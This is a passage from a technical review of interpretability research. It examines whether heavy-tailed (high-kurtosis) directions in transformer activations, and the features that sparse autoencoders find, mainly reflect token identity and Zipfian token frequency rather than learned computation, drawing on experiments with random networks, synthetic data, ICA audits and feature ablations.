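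$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

The output is again a combination of the same sparse signals, with different directions and noise. If $W$ is invertible, the kurtosis is unchanged, as it is under whitening. A random linear layer can change a token's direction but can't remove its heavy tail unless it discards dimensions.

Because real layers are not linear, another experiment used a small random network with one hidden layer. The toy data consisted of three heavy-tailed signals projected into two dimensions, where each signal formed an arm extending from the centre. After the data passed through the network, the arms were still visible and fewer points lay between them, which hints at amplification.

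The signals in that example came from a Lomax distribution with shape 1, which has an infinite mean and undefined kurtosis. The kurtosis measured in any sample depends mostly on its few largest values. The distribution's heavy tail also comes from occasional huge values, whereas a static embedding has the same size each time its token appears.

A larger test used 512 known directions in 256 dimensions, with an average of five active at a time. SAEs recovered these directions almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was set suitably. They also needed much less activity to reconstruct this data than Gaussian data with the same mean and standard deviation. Heap and colleagues then passed both datasets through a random network, and most of the difference disappeared. The network's outputs were fairly easy to reconstruct sparsely for both datasets.

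This result supports the amplification explanation, since even Gaussian input became more compressible. But the data could have become easier to reconstruct without developing heavier tails, because a random network may also concentrate variance in fewer directions. An SAE can reconstruct such data with fewer latents even if it is Gaussian.

The non-linearity creates some kurtosis of its own. A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, turns a standard Gaussian into a distribution with an excess kurtosis of about 2.4. Mixing the units afterwards quickly reduces this. The sum of eight such units, independent and equally weighted, has an excess kurtosis of only 0.3, far below the values in the hundreds that the single-token bound gives for Zipfian text.

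Heap and colleagues applied the same test to GloVe word vectors and the embedding matrices of Pythia models, but plotted results only for GloVe. The GloVe vectors were somewhat easier to reconstruct sparsely than Gaussian data, though the gap was smaller than in the toy data. Passing the vectors through a random network again made them easier to reconstruct. Each word counted once in this test, as in vocabulary weighting, so it doesn't measure the effect of Zipfian frequencies in running text.

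These toy networks have no attention and no residual stream to carry the static embedding past each layer. In a transformer, random attention may spread its weight fairly evenly over the preceding text, so that its output is close to an average that changes slowly from position to position. The random MLPs would then respond mostly to the current token. This would explain why token entropy stayed low at every depth, but the experiments don't isolate the mechanism.

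### Do trained and random networks share features?

SAEs with similar scores can still learn different features. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared features directly, using SAEs trained on Pythia-70M and on a randomized version that kept the trained embeddings. Both sets of SAEs reconstructed their activations well, explaining on average 75% and 71% of the variance, respectively.

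To match features, they ran the same 40,000 token occurrences through both models and paired features that tended to fire at the same positions. They discarded pairs that fired mainly on spaces or punctuation, and pairs whose strongest activations had no token in common. They then tested whether the remaining features had similar geometric relations in the two models. One of their measures finds the linear maps that best align the two sets of directions, so it would still detect a match if the random layers had only rotated or stretched the embeddings.

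The similarity was very low, and only about 1% of feature pairs remained after filtering. Lan and colleagues conclude that the much higher similarity they found between different trained models reflects learned computation, not merely the sparsity of text. The small remaining overlap is consistent with both networks having some single-token features.

However, the comparison probably understates that overlap. Under Zipf's law, tokens beyond about rank 3,500 would appear less than once on average in a sample of 40,000 tokens, so features for most of the vocabulary were unlikely to form a pair. The SAEs were also unreliable. Even between trained models, comparisons using Lan and colleagues' own SAEs kept only 2% to 4% of pairs, whereas those using published SAEs trained on about 80 times as much text kept 20% to 30%. Two SAEs that they trained on the same model with different random seeds had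 an average similarity of only 0.38 at matching layers.

The result is therefore more useful as evidence that trained and random networks differ than as a measure of how much token identity they share. It also gives no information about tails, because the similarity measures use the features' directions, not the distribution of their activations.

### Synthetic features with equal and unequal frequencies

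The correct set of features in a real model is unknown. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) therefore uses synthetic data built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. Each data point is a sum of about 20 active features with slightly varying strengths. In one dataset, every feature is active with the same probability, 0.00625. In the other, the logarithm of the probability is uniformly distributed, so the most common feature could be active about 20,000 times as often as the rarest.

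They trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, which matched the data. The results were:

| SAE type | Features recovered, equal probabilities | Features recovered, unequal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When the features had equal probabilities, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200, where a feature counts as found if some latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Yet BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka all explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many latents can be active for each data point, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

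When features had unequal probabilities, all four types explained about 71% of the variance and recovered mostly the common features. This makes sense because they are trained to reduce reconstruction error, and finding a rare feature would barely reduce it. The most common 7% of features account for half of all feature activations in this dataset, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%.

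Unequal frequencies lowered recovery for TopK SAEs but raised it for the other three types. The experiment shows that frequency can strongly affect which directions an SAE learns, even when no language model is involved.

Probabilities whose logarithms are uniformly distributed don't closely imitate token frequencies. They fall exponentially with rank, whereas under Zipf's law frequency falls as one over rank, which concentrates half the text in 0.3% of the vocabulary.

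A more important difference is that each position in a text holds one token, whereas each synthetic data point contains about 20 features. Applying the leverage calculation to the equal-probability dataset gives an excess kurtosis of less than 1 along every true feature's direction, because the other features account for most of the variance there. TopK still recovered almost all of the true features. An SAE can therefore find sparse features in data that provides almost no signal for a search based on high kurtosis.

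Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on activations from trained models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, but kept parts of the SAE random. In one variant, the directions used for reconstruction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This variant's latents averaged 0.88 on an interpretability test where chance is 0.5, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE.

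That restriction still left these latents plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

A stricter variant fixed the random directions that determine when each latent fires, so training adjusted only the thresholds and the reconstruction. About 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7. These latents fire when the activation's projection onto a random direction is large enough, so even random directions can yield readable examples in a trained model. Korznikov and colleagues didn't measure how many of those examples were single-token patterns.

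### The missing comparison

None of these experiments changes only token frequencies. Heap et al. and Lan et al. changed the weights, and resampling the embeddings removed token identity. Korznikov et al. varied only frequency, but they used synthetic features, without tokens or a transformer.

A direct test would be to run two texts through the same random network, one with Zipfian token frequencies and one with every token equally common, and compare the kurtosis at each layer. For random embeddings with 512 dimensions, as in Pythia-70M, the earlier derivation predicts a highest bound of about 220 for the Zipfian text and a value of about 5 for the other. Godey and colleagues fed equally common tokens to an untrained BERT block, but they measured cosines and did not run Zipfian text for comparison.

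Without such a test, the low token entropies show that a random network preserves token identity, but not how heavy the tails are along the corresponding directions. A latent can fire on one token even when that token contributes little of the variance along the latent's direction, and the excess kurtosis may then be small.

### Is finding token identity an error?

A random network carries information about token identity, so an SAE that finds a direction for "vegetables" in such a network has described it correctly. Heap and colleagues also note that a random network still performs a basic computation that an SAE might interpret faithfully. Their paper's original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, fits this view better than the current one.

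This is a good defence of SAEs, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail on trained models. But it doesn't justify treating a high interpretability score as evidence of learned computation, because randomized models get similar scores without having learned any computation. The same objection applies to kurtosis if random networks also have heavy-tailed token directions.

The objection may matter more for some inputs than for others. Heap and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues' 2024 study of chess transformers, in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that a rare word such as "serendipitous" already corresponds to a specific concept, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare.

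## Kurtosis measured in trained language models

In their ICA study, Liu and Han made the most detailed measurements of kurtosis in trained models and tested how much of the preceding text each heavy-tailed direction depends on. None of the experiments on untrained networks measured kurtosis.

### Random, SAE and ICA directions

Liu and Han studied GPT-2 Small, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they recorded a million activations at positions sampled uniformly from Pile-10k, a set of ten thousand documents from a large public text collection. Uniform sampling weights each token by how often it occurs in the text. The models processed up to 1,024 tokens of each document, so each activation was computed with the text that actually preceded it. They then normalized each activation vector.

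The excess kurtosis of the activations was measured along three sets of directions: 32,768 random directions per layer as a baseline, the ICA components, and the decoder directions of public SAEs, which are the vectors an SAE adds together to reconstruct an activation. In all three models, the random directions were close to Gaussian, the SAE directions had heavier tails, and the ICA directions had the heaviest.

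ICA was likely to come first because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative, since SAEs don't search for them.

The random directions look Gaussian because mixing many signals reduces their kurtosis. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) also derives this effect. Random weights leave about three times as much kurtosis as equal weights. The 50 GPT-2 components that Liu and Han later inspected by hand have a mean excess kurtosis of 44. If all 768 components were independent and had that mean, a random direction in the whitened space would have an excess kurtosis of about 3 × 44 / 770, or 0.17.

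Random directions are a lenient baseline for ICA directions, which were found by a search. If the researchers measured kurtosis on the same activations they used for fitting, the search could have produced some of it from noise. In a million independent Gaussian vectors, the direction aligned with any single vector has an excess kurtosis of about 0.6 in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions and 5.3 in Gemma's 2,304. The effect on ICA is probably smaller, because its objective gives single extreme points little weight. An effect of this size can't explain values in the tens or hundreds.

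### Effective receptive field

To find out what makes these directions non-Gaussian, Liu and Han defined a component's effective receptive field: the average number of tokens, counting the current one, that the model must read to reproduce the component's response. They calculated it as follows:

- Find the position where the component's score is largest in absolute value, and note its sign.
- Collect the positions where the score has the same sign and is more than half as large. There are typically about 20.
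- For each of these positions, run the model on the current token alone, then on the last two tokens, and so on up to eleven.
- Stop when the component is again among the 15 with the largest absolute scores and has its original sign. If this never happens, record 11.
- Average the recorded lengths.

A field of 1 means that the current token was enough in every example. The field is an average, so it can be 2 even if no example needs exactly two tokens, as when one token is enough in 15 of 20 examples and the other five need five tokens each.

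In all three models, components with higher excess kurtosis tended to have smaller fields. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values, was between −0.41 and −0.50. We would expect this if single tokens produce the heaviest tails. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in ranks, and Liu and Han describe the relationship as a correlational diagnostic.

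Most components in early layers had small fields, but some needed more context. Later layers had more contextual components but still had many that depended on a single token. Components with the largest fields were often most common in the middle layers.

The measure can overstate how local a component is, because it tests whether a short context can trigger the component, not whether a different context would suppress it. Suppose a component responds to "bank" unless the text is about a river. The word alone would trigger it, so its field would be 1 even though it depends on context. Shortening the text also moves the current token to the start of the input, so a component that responds to early positions in a document would tend to have a small field.

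The measure can also be wrong in the other direction. If the tokenizer splits a word into three tokens, a component for that word may have a field of 3. Liu and Han call the field a heuristic on their project website and list a more principled version as future work.

### A component for "after"

Four of the GPT-2 Small components show the range. The scores come from test sentences that the researchers wrote to match each label:

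| Label | Layer | Effective receptive field | Excess kurtosis | Scores in two matching sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After | 0 | 1.0 | 298 | −22.4, −22.7 |
| Scientific research, citation | 7 | 2.0 | 33 | −9.5, −16.0 |
| Gaming language | 10 | 3.2 | 31 | 21.5, 16.4 |
| Repetition of an earlier section header | 8 | 7.7 | 23 | −11.2, −7.5 |

Each component's sign is arbitrary, and whitening gives each component a standard deviation of 1. So both occurrences of "after", in sentences about homework and a puppy, were more than 22 standard deviations from the mean. When the researchers replaced "after" with "when" or "through", the scores changed to −1.0 and +1.5.

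The kurtosis and the scores limit how common such extreme values can be. An excess kurtosis of 298 means the fourth power of the score averages 301. If every "after" position scores about 22.5 and these positions account for nearly all of that average, they make up 301 / 22.5⁴ of the sample, or about 0.12%. They would then contribute about 60% of the variance along this direction. Liu and Han don't report how often "after" occurs in their sample, but 0.12% is plausible for a common function word.

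The single-token bound for GPT-2 Small peaks at about 365, so 298 is the right order of magnitude. The comparison can't be more precise than that because the prediction is for random static embeddings of equal length, while layer 0 is the output of the first block, where attention has already mixed in information from earlier tokens.

The prediction is less accurate about how many components have such heavy tails. It gave kurtosis bounds above 100 for roughly twice as many tokens as GPT-2 Small has dimensions, but only 5 of the 50 audited components exceed 100. For Gemma, which has 256,000 tokens, the same calculation gives a peak of about 1,100, but the highest value among 50 audited components is 234. Context in later layers, similar tokens that share a direction, and differences in embedding length could lower the measured values. ICA may also return directions other than the token-aligned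 ones.

The gaming component depends on context. It scored 16.4 on the word "by" in a sentence about healers overwhelmed by damage, but −0.3 in a matched sentence about a team overwhelmed by its workload. Its individual scores are almost as large as those for "after", so its lower kurtosis means such scores are rarer. At most about 470 of the million positions can score as high as 16.4 without pushing the excess kurtosis above 31. A sample with somewhat more gaming text could give the same component a higher kurtosis.

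### The audit of 150 components

Liu and Han sampled 50 components per model and had expert annotators label them. For each component, the annotators looked at the strongest examples, then wrote sentences that should trigger it and others that should not. They labeled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence and found no clear label for 8. A second expert tested the high-confidence labels with new sentences and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

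The annotators classed 54 components, or 36%, as word-level, meaning they mainly followed token identity. Another 11 responded to surface form, such as a particular letter. They classed 33 as phrase-level, 20 as sentence-level, and 25 as responding to a global topic, long-range repetition, position or a more complex condition. The other seven had no type.

Sorting the published values by excess kurtosis gives:

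| Excess kurtosis | Word or form | Phrase | Sentence or broader | No type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| 10 to 100 | 41 | 25 | 28 | 1 | 95 |
| Below 10 | 7 | 7 | 16 | 6 | 36 |

Nearly every component with an excess kurtosis above 100 follows token identity. The phrase-level exception is a Qwen component with an excess kurtosis of 268 and a field of 1.1, and even that is the word "end" according to the second expert. Most components fall between 10 and 100, and fewer than half of those are word- or form-level. A method that kept only the most extreme directions would therefore mostly find tokens, but lowering its cutoff to 10 would add many contextual patterns.

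The remaining component with an excess kurtosis above 100 is in layer 23 of Qwen, at 184. Annotators described what it responds to, with low confidence, as a memorized string in a code snippet, and it usually needed more context than the test allowed. Just twenty positions in a million could produce this kurtosis if each lay about 55 standard deviations from the mean. A citation marker component in Gemma's layer 25 also combines heavy tails (excess kurtosis of 94) with a wide field (7.5).

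Other components have unexpectedly low kurtosis. A component for "water" and "removed" in layer 0 of GPT-2 has an excess kurtosis of only 6.7, and one for "get" in layer 16 of Gemma has 4.4. These tokens may account for too little of the variance along their directions to produce high kurtosis.

Depth might explain part of the relationship between kurtosis and context, since early layers have more token-local components and may have heavier tails for other reasons. Splitting the audited components by depth, and leaving out the embedding layer, gives these medians:

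| Layers | Word or form | Sentence or broader |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 48 (40 components) | 11 (12 components) |
| Second half | 33 (21 components) | 16 (33 components) |

Token-local components have heavier tails in both halves, so depth doesn't fully explain the difference. The gap narrows from more than fourfold to about twofold, although these groups are small and mix three models. Some single-token components still have very heavy tails well into the network. The "if" component has an excess kurtosis of 134 in layer 7 of GPT-2, and the "only" component has 150 in layer 16 of Qwen.

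The audit supports the idea that token identity produces the heaviest tails, but it doesn't split any component's kurtosis into token and context parts. An annotator gives each component a single type, even if it responds both to a word and to the topic around it. A component with a word-level label can also depend on nearby tokens. One Qwen component with an excess kurtosis of 152 had the word-level label "Comma + a/the", but the second expert described it as an article after a comma, which depends on the preceding token.

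Five of the 150 components come from the embedding layer, where each token counts once, so their kurtosis isn't comparable with the rest. For Gemma's vocabulary, random embeddings of equal length would give a kurtosis of about 21 along any token-aligned direction. A component for "kick" has a kurtosis of 13, and one for smiley emoji has 89. The emoji value may be higher because many similar emoji tokens have embeddings that point in similar directions.

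### Kurtosis and interpretability scores

In an earlier study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on small Pythia models and compared each feature's interpretability score with the kurtosis and skew (a measure of asymmetry) of its activations. The correlation with the score is 0.24 for kurtosis and 0.19 for skew in the paper's text, but 0.15 and 0.20 in its table. Both correlations for kurtosis are weak, corresponding to about 6% and 2% of the variation in scores.

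Their scoring resembled the method that Heap and colleagues later used, but the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations on five strongly activating text fragments and five random ones.

Cunningham and colleagues explained the link by arguing, from the central limit theorem, that interference from other features is roughly Gaussian. They thought this also explained why ICA was the best alternative to SAEs that they tested. In layer 4, ICA components scored about as well as SAE features.

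Liu and Han propose a different reason. Components with high kurtosis tend to respond to narrow local patterns, so the top examples show the trigger and both people and language models can describe it easily. If so, a high score partly reflects how easy a feature is to explain. The results from untrained networks fit this explanation, because latents in those networks received high scores while responding to few tokens. Cunningham and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that language models have trouble recognizing patterns based on the next or previous token instead of the current one, which would lower the scores of contextual features.

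The audit suggests that kurtosis is more useful for ruling components out. Ten of the 150 components were near-Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less. Of these, six had no clear label, three had low-confidence labels, and one had a high-confidence label. Of the other 140, 126 had high-confidence labels, which covered both lexical and contextual patterns. However, the annotators weren't blind to the measurements, because their software displayed each component's kurtosis and effective receptive field.

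Cunningham and colleagues also found single-token features that depended on context. One activated on only some apostrophes, while other apostrophe features activated on contractions such as "I'll" or "don't".

### Other quantities called kurtosis

Two other lines of work calculate kurtosis over different sets of numbers, so their results can't replace the measurements above. In a table of activations with one row per text position and one column per coordinate, ICA Lens calculates the kurtosis of a projection across rows. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) instead calculates kurtosis across the coordinates within each row, then averages the result over many tokens. It doesn't subtract 3, so the Gaussian value is 3.

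"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" tests whether individual coordinates of the residual stream have a special status. If a model represents each feature by a random direction, the coordinates of an activation should look like draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation of the activations. Further experiments ruled out layer normalization as the cause and made finite numerical precision an unlikely one. The main suspect left was the Adam optimizer, because it rescales each parameter's update separately.

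Kurtosis across the coordinates of a single activation can be high even when no direction has a heavy tail across text. Suppose every activation has independent standard Gaussian coordinates, except that one has mean 20. A typical activation then has a kurtosis of about 74 across its coordinates, but every direction is exactly Gaussian across positions. A random rotation removes the signal that Elhage and colleagues found, whereas a token-aligned direction rotates with the data and keeps its kurtosis across positions.

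In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) calculate kurtosis from a model's weights without running any text through it. They multiply an MLP neuron's weight vector by the output matrix, which gives one number per vocabulary token for how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses it. High kurtosis across these numbers means the neuron acts strongly on a few tokens. With their method, ROTATE, they search for directions close to the original weight vector that have higher kurtosis, and treat each as one of the concepts mixed together in the neuron.

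As evidence that this kurtosis tracks meaning, they compared neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron's kurtosis was at the 90th percentile in Llama-2-7B and the 95th in OLMo-7B. Both groups used the same output matrix, so a general effect of that matrix is unlikely to explain the difference.

Each token counts once in this measure, but token frequency can still influence it through the lengths and directions of the output rows. Avrahamy and colleagues exclude known glitch tokens because the extreme lengths of their rows would pull the search toward them. They also found that this kurtosis rose sharply early in training, which they take as confirmation that it is learned. The rise shows that the architecture alone doesn't explain the kurtosis, but token frequency still could, because models also learn token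 frequencies early in training.

*DV-Lens* (2026) reports that, across eight models, the excess kurtosis of its parameter-based directions was on average 2.55 higher than that of matched random Gaussian directions. Like ROTATE's results, this figure describes the distribution over the vocabulary, not the distribution of activations in running text.

| Work | Values in one kurtosis calculation | How tokens count |
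|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, residual stream | One direction, a million text positions | By occurrence |
| Liu and Han, embedding layer | One direction, every row of the embedding matrix | Once each |
| Elhage and colleagues | All coordinates of one activation | Only in the average over positions |
| Avrahamy and colleagues | One weight vector, every row of the output matrix | Once each |

Forum discussions of whether activations are Gaussian usually concern values pooled across coordinates. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, pooled all coordinates of GPT-2's residual stream across a text and described the histogram as nearly Gaussian with extreme outliers. One commenter found that exponential tails fitted better, and another suggested a mixture of many Gaussians. A third reported from unpublished work that a logistic distribution, which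 has an excess kurtosis of 1.2, was probably a better model. This commenter also expected random directions to be more Gaussian than selected ones, as Liu and Han later found. Pooling coordinates with different variances can create heavy tails even if each coordinate is Gaussian, so these histograms give little information about token frequency.

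## Removing and deleting token features in trained models

Liu and Han's audit links the directions with the heaviest tails to token identity, but it doesn't show whether a trained model relies on them. Researchers in two studies intervened on token features in SAEs. Those in the first study gave the SAE a ready-made vector for every token, so it no longer had to learn those features. Those in the second deleted single-token features while the model was running and measured the effect on its predictions. Neither group measured kurtosis over running text.

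### Skewed training data

An SAE learns by reducing its average reconstruction error over running text, so an activation pattern that occurs a million times counts a million times as much as one that occurs once. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, argue that this imbalance fills SAEs with features for common tokens, because the last few tokens largely determine an activation, even in deep layers, and some short token sequences are vastly more common than others. In a longer forum version, they write that about 2,000 sequences in OpenWebText may be more than a million times as common as a rare one.

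Dooms and Wilhelm tested the first premise on about 38,000 prompts by comparing each final activation with the activations that single tokens produce on their own. The cosine similarity with the prompt's last token was high in every layer. This is weak evidence by itself, because activations that share a large common mean all have high cosine similarity with one another. A ranking test is more convincing. The closest match in the whole vocabulary was the last token or a near-identical form of it more than 20% of the time, even in Gemma 2B with its 256,000 tokens. They don't claim that a short sequence predicts the next token as well as the full text does.

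For the second premise, Dooms and Wilhelm examined RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small. These SAEs reconstruct common tokens with less error and fewer features than rare ones. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

In one test, they ran each token by itself through the model and used the results to predict which tokens would activate each layer-8 feature in longer text. About 76% of the features responded to some token on its own. Among those, the top prediction was correct for 39%, and at least one prediction was correct for 66%. These are about 30% and 50% of all the features, one below and one above the main estimate. They also labelled the first 21 features in that layer by hand. Nine responded to a single token, such as "recipe" or "told", and four to a collection of tokens.

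Token features are common in newer SAEs too. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists 15 features that respond to the word "the" in one layer of one public SAE. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked candidates for reasoning features depended heavily on a small set of tokens, with the share varying by model, layer and dataset.

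These results don't isolate frequency as the cause. Token features would also be common if token identity accounted for a large part of every activation, regardless of how often each token appeared. Separating the two explanations would require training an SAE on activations from a dataset in which every token appeared equally often, which Dooms and Wilhelm didn't do.

### A lookup vector for every token

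Their remedy adds one learned vector per token to the SAE's output. For an activation $a$ at a position that holds token $t$, the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(a) + b_{\text{dec}} + \ell_t ,$$

where $f(a)$ holds the feature activations, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant and $\ell_t$ is the lookup vector for token $t$. The features now only need to supply what $\ell_t$ leaves out, which is mostly context. Each lookup vector starts as half the activation that its token produces alone, and then changes during training along with the rest of the SAE. The encoder, which calculates $f(a)$, still receives the full activation.

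In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, SAEs with lookup vectors matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active features. TopK SAEs with lookup vectors also outperformed those without them in every layer tested, from 5 to 11, and reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality six to ten times faster. Similar gains appeared in layers 12, 16 and 20 of Pythia-1.4B. In layer 12, replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 7.6% without lookup vectors and 4.5% with them, although both SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens of text.

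The learned features changed as well. Fewer than 5% of them fired on any single token presented alone. Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 features from each of five SAEs without knowing which SAE they came from. Complexity runs from 1 for a single token to 5 for deep semantics, and consistency from 1 for no discernible pattern to 5 for no exceptions:

| SAE, layer 8 of GPT-2 Small | Complexity | Consistency |
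|---|---|---|
| RES-JB | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Standard | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Standard with lookup vectors | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| TopK with lookup vectors | 3.0 | 4.2 |

They call these scores preliminary because they scored only 20 features per SAE. RES-JB has no lookup vectors but scores almost as high on complexity as the two SAEs that have them, so other training choices must also matter. A mistake also left the lookup vectors at their starting values in the standard SAE used for the reconstruction comparison.

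A commenter on the forum version objected that the comparison is uneven because the lookup table adds 50,257 vectors to an SAE with only 12,288 features, and a larger dictionary generally reconstructs better. Dooms and Wilhelm replied that an SAE with eight features per dimension plus lookup vectors still beat an ordinary one with 64 per dimension. Those two are similar in size, with about 56,000 and 49,000 vectors. But the ordinary SAE had trained on only 130 million tokens and was still improving slightly faster at the end, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap. The lookup SAEs also tended to have more dead features, which never respond strongly. In layers 5 to 10, these made up between 10% and 50% of their features.

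The lookup table changes the SAE but not the model or its activations, so heavy-tailed directions stay heavy-tailed and the token information remains. Dooms and Wilhelm took the final activation from a 128-token prompt and found the lookup vector with the highest cosine similarity to it. This recovered the last token 98% of the time in layer 5 and 88% in layer 10.

Context features may depend on this token information. In an earlier version, Dooms and Wilhelm also removed the token directions from the encoder's input. A feature for "Golden Gate Bridge" normally fires on each of the three words when the preceding text fits. Without the token directions, such features tended not to fire directly, which made them harder to interpret.

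### Single-token features in six models

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million features from public SAEs for six models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B. To identify single-token features, they took each feature's 20 top activating tokens and applied three criteria:

- The largest activation exceeds the second largest by at least 30% of its own value.
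- One token and its variants fill at least 60% of the list.
- The token begins a word, which excludes fragments from the middle of words.

In GPT-2 Small, 331 of the 364 features that passed (91%) were in layer 0. This concentration is less surprising given that the layer-0 SAE reads the residual stream before the first block, according to Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page. Its features can therefore respond only to the static embedding plus the position vector. Liu and Han's layer 0, by contrast, is the output of the first block. The public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B also read the residual stream after a block's MLP, according to *ContextBench* (2025), so their layer 0 includes some context.

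The criteria are also strict. Only 1.3% of the features in GPT-2's layer 0 met them, even though every input there consists of a token and a position. Dropping the whole-word criterion raises the number of qualifying features across all layers from 364 to 4,227. In layer 8, Cho and colleagues found only one qualifying feature among the 24,576 in the RES-JB SAE, while Dooms and Wilhelm found token features to be widespread in the same SAE. The first criterion excludes any feature that responds about equally to its top two entries, and the second excludes features shared by several unrelated tokens. Both kinds of feature can still help reconstruct common tokens.

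For their ablation experiments, Cho and colleagues used another detector, which compares each feature's direction with the rows of the model's embedding matrix. It counts a feature as single-token if its best match has a cosine above 0.2 and stands out from the second best more than it does for 99% of the features in that layer. The second condition limits single-token features to about 1% of any layer, which probably explains why most of the SAE types they compared in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B had nearly the same share, between 0.92% and 0.99%.

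It also affects the comparison between models. Cho and colleagues describe Gemma's single-token features as spread across layers, and layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B holds only 82 of that model's 2,626 (about 3%). But the Gemma counts come from the capped detector, which cannot find a large concentration in any layer, while the GPT-2 counts come from the three criteria above.

Cho and colleagues also report a kurtosis of 2.65 for single-token features and −0.08 for the others. They appear to have calculated these values over each feature's short list of top activations, so they aren't comparable with kurtosis over running text. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the first criterion makes such a difference likely.

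### Which tokens get a feature

In GPT-2's layer 0, 66.5% of the single-token features belong to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency. Cho and colleagues call this a "Goldilocks zone": these tokens are common enough to deserve a feature of their own, but not so common that the model handles them mainly through context. The bands contain very different numbers of tokens, however. Dividing by the size of each band gives:

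| Frequency rank | Tokens in band | Share of the 331 features | Approximate number of features | Features per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.7% | 19 | 19 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 66.5% | 220 | 24 |
| Beyond 10,000 | 40,257 | 27.8% | 92 | 2.3 |

A token in the top 1,000 is about as likely to have a single-token feature as one in the middle band. With only 19 features in the top band, the difference between 19 and 24 could easily be due to chance. The rate drops clearly only beyond rank 10,000, where it falls about tenfold.

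The middle band stands out in the original analysis because Cho and colleagues compared single-token features with the remaining features. Of those remaining features, 26.7% have a top token in the middle band and 20.4% have one among the 1,000 most common tokens. The share of single-token features in the top 1,000 is therefore lower than the share of other features, but no lower than expected from the number of tokens in that group.

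For random embeddings of equal length, the single-token bound predicts that kurtosis along token-aligned directions peaks near rank 129. The top band includes that rank but, at 1,000 tokens, is too wide to show a peak there. More importantly, the bound concerns how heavy a direction's tails are, while the table counts how many tokens have a feature that passes three criteria.

There is no reason to expect SAE features to favour the tokens with the highest kurtosis. The leverages in GPT-2 Small add up to 768, so only a limited number of tokens can dominate the variance along their own directions. An SAE with 24,576 features can also pick out tokens that don't dominate the variance, because each feature outputs zero below a threshold. In the idealised calculation, the token at rank 10,000 supplies only about 1% of the variance along its direction, so its kurtosis bound is only 15. But it lies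 about 38 standard deviations from the mean, so a threshold can separate it easily.

The size of the dictionary also limits how many tokens can have their own feature. The SAE has 24,576 features, about half the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Under Zipf's law, giving one feature to each of the 24,576 most common tokens would cover about 94% of the text, and a separate feature for any rarer token would barely reduce the average error. Similarly, Dooms and Wilhelm describe the most common tokens as occupying whole features, while less common ones share a feature with similar tokens. Shared features would tend to fail Cho and colleagues' criteria, which fits the drop beyond rank 10,000.

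### Deleting a feature

To delete a feature, Cho and colleagues subtract its contribution from the residual stream wherever the feature is active, then run the rest of the model. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and direction $w_i$, the residual stream activation $a$ becomes $a - f_i w_i$. They then measure the change in the logit of the feature's token, which is the score the model gives that token before converting scores to probabilities. They do this on 4,096 OpenWebText sequences of 128 tokens each.

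For every layer, they tested whether deleting single-token features lowered this logit more than deleting other features with similar activation strengths. After correction for multiple tests, the effect was significant in 178 of 208 conditions, where a condition is one layer of one model with one family of SAEs. This total excludes GPT-2 because they tested only one of its layers. The effect was also significant in that layer.

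| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Median logit change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
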